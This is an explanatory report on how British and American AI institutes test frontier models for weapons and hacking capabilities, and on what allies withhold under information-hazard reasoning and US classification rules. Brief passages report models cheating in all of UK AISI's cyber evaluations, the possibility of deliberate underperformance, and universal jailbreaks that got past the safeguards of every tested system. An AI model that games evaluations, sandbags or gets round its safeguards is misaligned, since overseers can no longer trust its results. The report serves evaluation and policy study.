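# Classified AI test results and what allied AI institutes withhold from one another

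## Government AI institutes and how they test for dangerous capabilities

Several governments run institutes that test how far advanced AI models could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or attack computer systems. The results of these tests are called dangerous-capability findings. The institutes publish some findings and share others only with selected agencies and companies. Governments also classify some, so that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see them. Allied governments that want to respond together to a dangerous model can therefore end up working from different evidence.

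Britain and the United States found themselves in roughly this position when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model and published its results six days later, according to The New York Times's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, which the testers estimate would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The testers could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system, because nobody was defending their network and the model faced no penalty for setting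 off alarms.

American intelligence agencies, working with Anthropic, tested Mythos on government systems that are supposed to be highly secure. Public knowledge of the results comes from two people. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that the model had identified weaknesses in these systems within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had earlier made a stronger claim at a Senate hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The NSA declined to comment, and the details are almost certainly classified because they would describe weaknesses in classified systems.

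Both governments had decisions to make about this family of models. UK AISI advised organisations to keep up basic defences such as regular security updates and strict access controls. In June, the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The American test was directly relevant to the question the British testers had left open, so it matters a good deal whether British officials had seen the result. Public information does not show whether they had.

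### The institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees, who The New York Times said came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public account of two years of testing, says the institute had studied more than 30 systems.

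The American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. American testing also happens outside the centre. The centre convenes a taskforce on national security risks, TRAINS, whose founding members included experts from the Defense and Energy Departments and the NSA. Intelligence agencies ran the Mythos tests on government systems. The centre's knowledge can therefore differ considerably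 from the government's as a whole, and a British tester on good terms with the centre may learn little about what the rest of the government knows.

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with US AISI as the first chair. The members work together on methods and joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their access to models for testing is unequal. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, which left eight of the ten members without their own test results for the model.

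### How a dangerous-capability test runs

Testers first need access to the model. The developer usually keeps it on its own machines and lets the testers send it prompts remotely. Access before the model's general release is called pre-deployment access, and it gives the company a chance to fix problems before the public can exploit them.

Neither British nor American law compels a developer to give the government access to its models for testing. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access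 to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), pointed out that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the order, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. This is decent evidence of pressure on companies, but both episodes concerned the release of a model, and neither shows a company being forced to hand one over for testing.

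Developers often give testers a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn hardly anything from a refusal about what the model could do without the safeguard. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one case, in which OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) "helpful-only" models that lacked certain guardrails, along with prototypes of its safety systems, and switched off the mechanism that would normally ban a suspicious account. Testers also can't assume that safeguards will hold. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it has tested. One took an expert 10 minutes, while one for a different model released six months later took more than 7 hours.

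Once an institute has access to a model, knowledge is the easiest thing to measure. UK AISI has written more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and it gave the same questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models of 2025 scored roughly 61% in biology, about 60% higher than the experts' score. In longer tasks, the model writes a complete laboratory protocol, which automated graders mark from 1 to 10. A protocol marked below 5 lacks at least one essential component. The institute also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that a good mark meant a workable procedure.

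Agent tasks measure whether a model can act on what it knows. Testers give it software tools and a goal, then let it work through many steps alone. The simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges. A cyber range, such as the 32-step corporate network, combines many such problems across a whole network. These results go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed the institute's other range, a simulation involving industrial control technology. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network in 6 of 10.

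None of this involves a human attacker, but for weapons the worry is mostly what a person could do with the model's help. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, only one of which may use AI, and compare the groups' success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and nobody taught the participants how to do them. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed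 the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chances or cutting them by three quarters. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, again with an interval that includes no effect.

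Other measurements look much more alarming. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also found substantial uplift on biology problems that people solve at a computer. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

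These results are compatible, because writing a good protocol is a different skill from keeping cells alive for weeks. Hong and colleagues also saw their participants struggle to get correct answers from the models, which often supplied wrong DNA sequences. Still, an official who had seen only the protocol result would brief ministers very differently from one who had seen only the laboratory result, even though both would be reporting real data.

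Uplift trials are slow as well. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a hacking trial that UK AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. The trial had 157 participants attempt three simulated attacks, and half of the participants used AI. The uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, although on the easiest attack AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Half of those with AI also ran into refusals, so the trial partly measured the safeguards. The first sessions took place in September 2025, and the results came out in late May 2026. In between, UK AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first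 AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and Mythos then beat even the faster trend. Trials with people give governments the most realistic evidence, but adversaries have probably stopped using the tested model by the time the results arrive.

All of these numbers depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. Much of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that a non-optimised one needed. The size of the budget also affects results. On the corporate network, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the testers' limit of 100 million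 tokens (the units of text a model processes). A model might also underperform on purpose. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models reasoning openly about doing so and found none, but a model could underperform deliberately without reasoning about it openly.

Completing an attack in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but failing shows only that the model could not do it with that scaffold and budget. A better-funded tester might get a different result. Two institutes that reach opposite conclusions about the same model may simply have put in different amounts of effort, and they cannot find this out unless they compare methods.

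The testers then compare the score, often with the performance of human experts or a difficulty scale based on the experience a person would need to do the task. They can also compare it with a threshold that triggers action. Under Trump's order, the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

Finally, the institutes report their findings to the developer and to parts of government. According to OpenAI, CAISI combined two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent with another technique to build an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI's exchange with UK AISI was longer, with roughly weekly meetings, more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and new tests after each set of fixes. Within government, UK AISI works with Britain's national security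 agencies, and CAISI had its interagency taskforce. A developer that works with both institutes hears from both, so it may know more about their combined findings than either government does.

### Classifying and withholding

People often use "secret" for four different things a government can do with this work, and they leave an ally in different positions.

Classifying a finding puts it under a government's secrecy rules, and officials can decide to do this before the finding exists. Trump's June order did so by calling for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. Classification restricts who may see a result, but an ally's cleared staff may still be allowed to see it.

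An institute can withhold a finding from a partner without classifying it. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, The New York Times reported. Foreign institutes outside that group don't receive it, whether or not it is classified. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre, CAISI, had stopped publishing its research, but allies may still receive some of it privately.

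An institute can also publish a score but withhold the test behind it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute withheld information about its methodology for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A partner that has only the score cannot rerun the test on the next model or check whether the testers pushed the previous model as hard as its own staff would have.

A partner institute that is denied access to the model itself cannot produce its own findings. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them. By 12 October, the White House had dropped its request that the companies hold the models back, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

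## Which parts of a test result are dangerous to disclose

A dangerous-capability finding has several parts, although officials speak of sharing or withholding "a result". The parts range from a one-line verdict on a model to laboratory instructions that the model wrote, and some would be far more useful to an attacker than others. An institute that wants to help an ally without helping an attacker has to work out which parts are dangerous to share.

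### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can be hazardous too, because a capable reader may be able to fill in the details. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make someone else more likely to succeed in building one. He also described an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to information makes it more dangerous even if it is already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through countless possible attacks to find a good one.

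Research can also create dangerous information. In Bostrom's military example, a country develops a new weapon and then has to fight an enemy that has obtained the design. AI testing has a milder version of this problem. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a model to raise its score on cyber tasks, it also made a better tool for attacking computers.

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the information's benefits far outweigh its risks. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices an idea being hidden may infer that it is valuable.

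Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, proposed some more practical tests. Information is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already widely available, especially if it supplies the hardest missing piece. It is also more hazardous if it can substitute for something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill. The hazard can change over time, for instance when a laboratory technique becomes cheap.

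They also gave two historical examples of official alarm leading an enemy to pursue a weapon. When Western governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those governments considered the weapons useful, and it developed and used its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. A warning can therefore be hazardous even if it has no technical content. Both of these warnings were public, though, and an official who passes the same warning privately to an ally creates much less of this risk.

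### The parts of a finding

The shortest part of a test result is the headline judgement, for example that a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A hostile reader learns from it which model is worth obtaining, which matters most if the developer has not yet released or advertised that model. An ally learns enough to warn its own agencies and decide what to test first, but cannot check whether the judgement is right. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, proposes dividing such information between the public, trusted networks and a few responsible parties. It places high-level findings in the public tier, except those that confirm a specific new threat or an exploitable weakness in a model.

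A score adds a number to the verdict. Attackers can use it for little besides comparing models. Allies can compare it with their own results if they also know what it means. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, noted that companies sometimes describe a model as above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. A breakdown of the score by task is more sensitive than the total, because an attacker who knows which steps the model fails at knows which kind of specialist to recruit.

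The test questions and answer key would give an attacker a list of the problems that government specialists consider hardest, along with the solutions. An ally could use the same material to test the next model without waiting for its partner. Disclosure to developers is also a risk, because a model that has seen the questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Testers can reveal something about the questions without publishing them. McCaslin and colleagues included an invented example in which black bars cover the pathogen, the trait and the procedure. Readers can still see that a good answer needs four protocol steps running to roughly 600 words, which is enough to judge how demanding the question is.

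The interests of allies and attackers conflict most directly over the elicitation method. An attacker with a good scaffold or a working jailbreak can do more with the same model. An ally needs the method to interpret a low score, which may reflect too little effort or an active safeguard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same trade-off when companies disclose their internal methods and results to outside testers. Disclosure helps the testers interpret their own findings and verify the company's safety claims, but increases the security risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted companies to publish elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement, so the methods went into the tier for trusted networks. As a compromise, companies could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation and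 the general approach, such as giving the model tools. The forum would disclose a specific jailbreak only to the developer and others who need to act, at least until the developer has fixed it or a set period has passed (the forum suggests 12 months).

The model's outputs during the test include protocols, computer code and advice. On their own, they are less dangerous than they look, because anyone with access to the same model, in the same state, could ask it for similar text. The testers add knowledge of which outputs are good. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial struggled to get correct answers from the models. Outputs graded by experts would solve that problem, particularly if someone had also carried out the procedures successfully. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) warns that demonstrating a biological threat in practice may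 create more of an information hazard than describing it in theory, and recommends taking as few steps towards a real hazard as possible.

Allies want the outputs for a different reason, to see how the model got its score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A partner with only the success rate can't tell how many of the successes were real.

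The last part is the threat scenario, which connects a test to a possible attack by specifying who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and where AI would help. A complete scenario is close to an attack plan, but without any scenario an ally can't tell whether a high score on laboratory questions has much to do with weapons. A short version is often enough. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with no more than an undergraduate scientific education and about $15,000. The Frontier Model Forum would share complete scenarios only with trusted contacts, and would keep most of the detail private even from them when the potential harm is very large.

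*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal hazardous biomedical information, shows that dividing a test in this way is practical. Its public material includes the scoring rubric, the analysis code, the aggregate results and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 core scenarios, with placeholders for restricted names, quantities and procedures. Outsiders can check the statistics and the logic of the test, but they have to trust the developers that the hidden details were realistic.

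### How the four domains differ

Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the danger of a piece of information depends on who can misuse it. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, while a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Biological attacks fall between the two, because they require varying amounts of money, equipment and hands-on skill.

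In biology and chemistry, the most sensitive parts of a test result are usually the outputs and anything that reveals the missing steps between public knowledge and a working weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish such studies, may accidentally violate national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often test AI on harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. An institute can share the outputs of such a test much more freely, but the explanation of why the substitute resembles the real task is sensitive. An ally needs this explanation to know how seriously to take the score.

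Governments protect the correct answers to many nuclear weapons design questions by law, so even the answer key to an AI test on the subject is secret. Marking an answer as right confirms a secret, and marking it as wrong helps the reader eliminate a possibility. An allied institute without cleared nuclear specialists could not reliably grade a serious test of its own or check another institute's. Secrecy is strictest in this domain although it has the fewest potential misusers. Those few are governments that may already have the materials and engineers, so a missing design detail could be very valuable to them.

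The sensitivity of a cyber finding depends heavily on what the model attacked. UK AISI could publish how far Mythos Preview got through its 32-step corporate network because the network is a simulation. The American agencies that tested Mythos on real classified systems could not publish equivalent results. Scores on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, reveal no new flaws because the test has models exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

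Cyber findings also lose sensitivity in a way that biological ones don't, because engineers can fix software faster than anyone can protect people against a biological threat. Once the affected organisations have installed a fix, a description of the flaw is mostly harmless. The technique a model used to find the flaw may stay sensitive for longer, because it could reveal similar flaws elsewhere.

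### The argument for secrecy

The case for withholding some part of a finding from an ally rests on four premises:

1. An attacker could use it.
2. The attacker could not easily get it elsewhere.
3. Sharing it with the ally makes a leak more likely.
4. The harm that secrecy prevents is greater than the defence it costs.

One can write the last two as a comparison. Let *p* be the additional chance of a leak if the ally receives the material, *H* the additional harm a leak would cause and *B* the defensive value of the material to the ally. Withholding makes sense if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but separating them shows where an argument for secrecy is weak. *H* includes only harm that attackers could not do without the leak, so it shrinks towards zero if they can get the same material elsewhere.

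A bare score is of little use to an attacker. "The model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges" contains no instructions. An attacker could use it mainly to choose a model, and could test a public model directly. The case for secrecy is somewhat stronger for an unreleased model, because a hostile government might decide from a remarkable score that the model was worth stealing. Even then, the score is dangerous only if it leaks, and an ally might need it urgently. The risk of misuse therefore seems a weak reason to withhold scores from allies, except where a detailed breakdown points to the missing steps.

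How easily attackers could get the material elsewhere is changing quickly. Anyone can generate outputs from a released model, though without the testers' grading. Specialised tools may also be getting easier to reproduce. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools and so get around the safeguards on existing ones. UK AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information, to help assess whether controlling access to such tools still works. If agents can do this well, keeping a tool or scaffold secret delays attackers less than it used to.

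Even easily discovered facts can be dangerous to publish. Lewis and colleagues distinguished between a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know such a fact already, and many unsophisticated ones, who may struggle to discover it. The argument for secrecy is therefore stronger for material that would help amateurs than for material that only a foreign intelligence service could use, since the service may well have worked it out already.

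Sharing a test result with more people almost certainly makes a leak more likely, but how much more depends on how many people are added. Suppose each additional reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks that year is about 0.5% with five additional readers and about 9.5% with 100. The rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk that someone hacks the ally's computers, which may be the larger risk. Still, it suggests that a government worried about leaks can often limit the number of foreign readers instead of excluding the ally altogether.

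The argument most often goes wrong when comparing harm and defence, because the harm done by secrecy is easy to overlook. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to stop anyone from using it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. This also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment or checking the claim. When other laboratories did get samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, which meant that secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. An AI institute could do the same with a mistaken finding if no partner had the material to check it.

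In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus enabled it to kill vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could modify smallpox in a similar way. Lewis and colleagues thought disclosure needed a stronger justification here than in the toxin case, because the worst outcome was a catastrophe threatening civilisation. A decade later, two teams made a dangerous bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals in the laboratory. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the work, which would help malicious people. Defenders of the work wanted people monitoring wild bird flu to know which mutations to look for, since secrecy would make a natural pandemic harder to see coming. The public dispute also drew attention to the research the board wanted to restrict.

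Negative results are a different hard case. If a model can't do something dangerous, there seems to be nothing to hide, and some of the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum argued for more openness about such results. Openness is also more useful here, because a model's failure is informative only if the testers tried hard and chose a suitable test. McCaslin and colleagues want testers to say in advance which score would rule a capability out. An ally told only that a model "did not reach the threshold" can't tell whether the testing was careful, and might be reassured without good reason.

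Even when the current model fails a test, the test's questions and answer key remain as sensitive as before, because the next model may pass it. An institute that publishes all its reassuring results and withholds all its alarming ones also reveals information, because adversaries can look for the model missing from the list. A fixed policy of publishing the same parts of every result would avoid this, but the institute would occasionally have to disclose an alarming headline result.

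### How long secrecy helps

Keeping a model's abilities secret is less useful once attackers can download an equally capable model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. After release, the developer can't monitor how people use it, ban anyone or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured how far leading open-weight models trail closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. For each open-weight model, the testers looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the 32-step corporate network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.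 The institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The true gap may be slightly shorter, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models. The measurement is also weaker for long attacks than for short tasks, because the long attacks were tested on only a few simulated networks. It covers a period before the big jump in hacking ability that UK AISI saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and UK AISI does not claim to know how soon open-weight models will catch up with those two.

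Early evidence suggests that how long a secret lasts depends on the ability it concerns. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it planned to make available for download by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, 100 days before Kimi K3's release. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Occasional success against a weakly defended network therefore spread within months, but reliable exploitation of serious flaws had not spread by July.

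A full run on the corporate network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker using a cheap model with no safeguards to get past can afford many failed attempts.

UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to strengthen their systems using the best closed models, which is an argument for telling defenders quickly. If officials need two months to prepare a version of a finding that an ally may see, they use up 29% to 50% of a gap of four to seven months. The RAND hacking trial took about eight months from its first session to publication, which is longer than the gap itself.

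Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, the headline and score of an old finding lose most of their sensitivity. The answer key to a biological test remains as sensitive as before. A good elicitation method may become more dangerous, because an attacker can now use it on a model that nobody monitors. A government that released the whole file at that point could therefore disclose the method just when it had become more dangerous.

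The cyber estimate does not apply to biology, as UK AISI cautions. Developers of open-weight biological models can try to remove dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this worked well for protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training by a user. For a careful developer's model, the gap could therefore be longer in biology than in cyber, but it could close suddenly when somebody retrains the model.

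### What UK AISI leaves out, and what that hides

UK AISI has given different reasons for secrecy at different times. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It planned to publish some of its results, without proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it gave preventing misuse as the reason.

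These reasons support different restrictions. If the worry is that developers will train their models on the test, the institute should keep the questions from developers but can share them with a partner government that can keep them confidential. If the worry is that terrorists will learn from the answer key, the institute has to consider the risk of every additional reader. Commercial confidentiality has little to do with danger, although it may determine what an ally sees.

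The UK AI Security Institute's practice has varied by subject as well. In its first results, published in May 2024, it gave the five models it had tested colour names such as red and purple, as Tech.eu reported in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers could learn about the general state of AI but not which product to worry about. A year later, *Our Research Agenda* (2025) described the institute's cyber research at some length, including a suite of more than 80 automated tests, but a footnote excluded all detail of its work on dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that can be used for good or harm. The institute published chemistry and biology scores that December, but as general trends and not as a comparison of models or developers. In 2026 it published detailed cyber results for named models, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, while the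 two chemistry and biology studies it published in October were about general questions.

Much of this fits the differences between the domains, since results from a simulated network are safe to publish and good biological protocols are not. It is less clear why a biological score for a named, released model would be dangerous, given that the institute published that the best models of 2025 beat people with doctorates. The most plausible explanation is the attention hazard, because a ranking would show amateurs which model to use. That is a reason to keep the ranking from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from an allied institute.

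Critics of secrecy reply that it also protects weak tests from scrutiny. McCaslin and colleagues found that companies' reports on their models often omit basic information about methods. OpenAI, for example, turned a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one, which may well have improved it, but outsiders can't interpret the score without knowing what changed. Bostrom quotes an older, more cynical objection from Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power". Kantrowitz thought that openness, at least in peacetime, would even make a country militarily stronger. Insiders plausibly do have an incentive to keep secrets to preserve their power, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that any particular secret is unnecessary.

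The criticism is most persuasive for information that has no plausible use in an attack. McCaslin and colleagues' standard has 28 criteria covering details such as how many questions a test contained, who graded the answers, how often the graders agreed, whether safeguards were active and how uncertain the score is. They consulted biosecurity experts and changed or dropped criteria that might expose sensitive information. An institute could meet most of the criteria without helping anyone make a weapon. UK AISI already meets some of them, since it has published the number of its biology questions, the experts' scores and the outline of its grading scale.

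McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show details that really are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then states publicly what it has checked. This works when the company is withholding the details. When the institute itself is withholding them, another body has to check them, and few organisations outside the same government have both the expertise and the permission to do so. A partner institute in an allied country is one of the few candidates, but it can vouch for the test only if it receives the parts withheld from the public.

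## How a result becomes classified and who controls it afterwards

The American rules that determine whether an ally may see a test result mostly predate advanced AI. Officials wrote them for intelligence reports and weapons programmes, and testers must now apply them to scores, transcripts and answer keys.

Suppose an intelligence agency has a secret report on how a particular group tried to make a nerve agent. A tester at the American centre turns the report into 40 questions and puts them to an unreleased model, which answers 31 correctly. A colleague at UK AISI then asks to see the result.

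### From a secret source to a secret result

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for US classified information. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

Under the order, an official can classify something only if four conditions hold:

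1. The official has the authority to create secrets, which few officials do.
2. The US government owns the information, produced or commissioned it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include intelligence sources, scientific matters relating to national security, weaknesses in important systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official expects that a leak would damage national security and can describe how.

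Information is Confidential if a leak would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies.

In the example, someone at the intelligence agency made these judgements when the agency wrote its report, so the tester doesn't make them again. Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must keep it classified in the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it doesn't require the authority to classify information in the first place. The tester copies the level from the source, along with the date the classification ends. If there are several sources, the latest date applies.

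The implementing regulation, *Identification and Markings* in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), expressly excludes the reason for classification from what the tester copies into the test report. A cleared reader can therefore see that the report is classified but not what harm the original official was worried about, which makes it harder to argue that the harm has nothing to do with the score.

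The rules don't make every result of a secret test secret. Officials have to mark each portion of a document separately, usually paragraph by paragraph, and the document as a whole takes the level of its most highly classified portion. A paragraph that quotes the questions would be secret, but a sentence reporting that the model answered 31 of 40 chemistry questions might well be unclassified, because it reproduces nothing from the intelligence report.

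The score could still become secret in several ways. Agencies write classification guides that specify in advance what staff should classify, and a guide could cover every score on a particular test. Officials can also classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something damaging that none reveals alone. The total of 31 reveals little, but a table of which questions the model got right could show which stages of making the agent it can help with. The whole table might be secret even if each line is unclassified. The eCFR rule requires clear instructions on when the items form a secret and when they don't, so an ally could in principle receive some of the lines.

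Some databases can't determine the correct classification level for each search's results. The regulation's default is then to mark the results at the highest level of anything in the database. An institute that stores secret and ordinary transcripts together may therefore struggle to share even the ordinary ones with an ally.

A tester may also unexpectedly find a dangerous result in an unclassified test. A tester who lacks the authority to classify it must protect it as though it were secret and send it to an agency that has the authority. That agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Thirty days is a long delay if open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones, as UK AISI estimated for cyber abilities.

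American secrecy normally lasts much longer than that gap. An official who classifies something has to set a date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official can't determine one, the default is 10 years, which can be extended to 25. A leak doesn't end the secrecy automatically. The event an official chooses has to be "reasonably definite and foreseeable", and it could plausibly be the release of an open-weight model that matches the score. That would suit AI test results much better than 10 years, but it would be a bad rule for the answer key, which stays dangerous.

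The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and it lets people with authorised access challenge a classification. But according to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting at the panel that makes the final decision, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. So an appeal is unlikely to help an ally that needs a finding within weeks.

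### Which foreigners may read it

A secret's classification level determines how carefully people must protect it, and separate markings determine who may receive it. *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, governs these markings for American intelligence.

The most restrictive marking for an ally is NOFORN, or "not releasable to foreign nationals". The Defense Security Service's *A Quick Reference Guide to Two Dissemination Controls* explains that nobody may give NOFORN information to a foreign government in any form without approval from officials responsible for foreign disclosure. REL TO names the countries that may receive the information. A report marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR" can go to cleared British readers with a need to know, but sending it to Japan would require a new decision.

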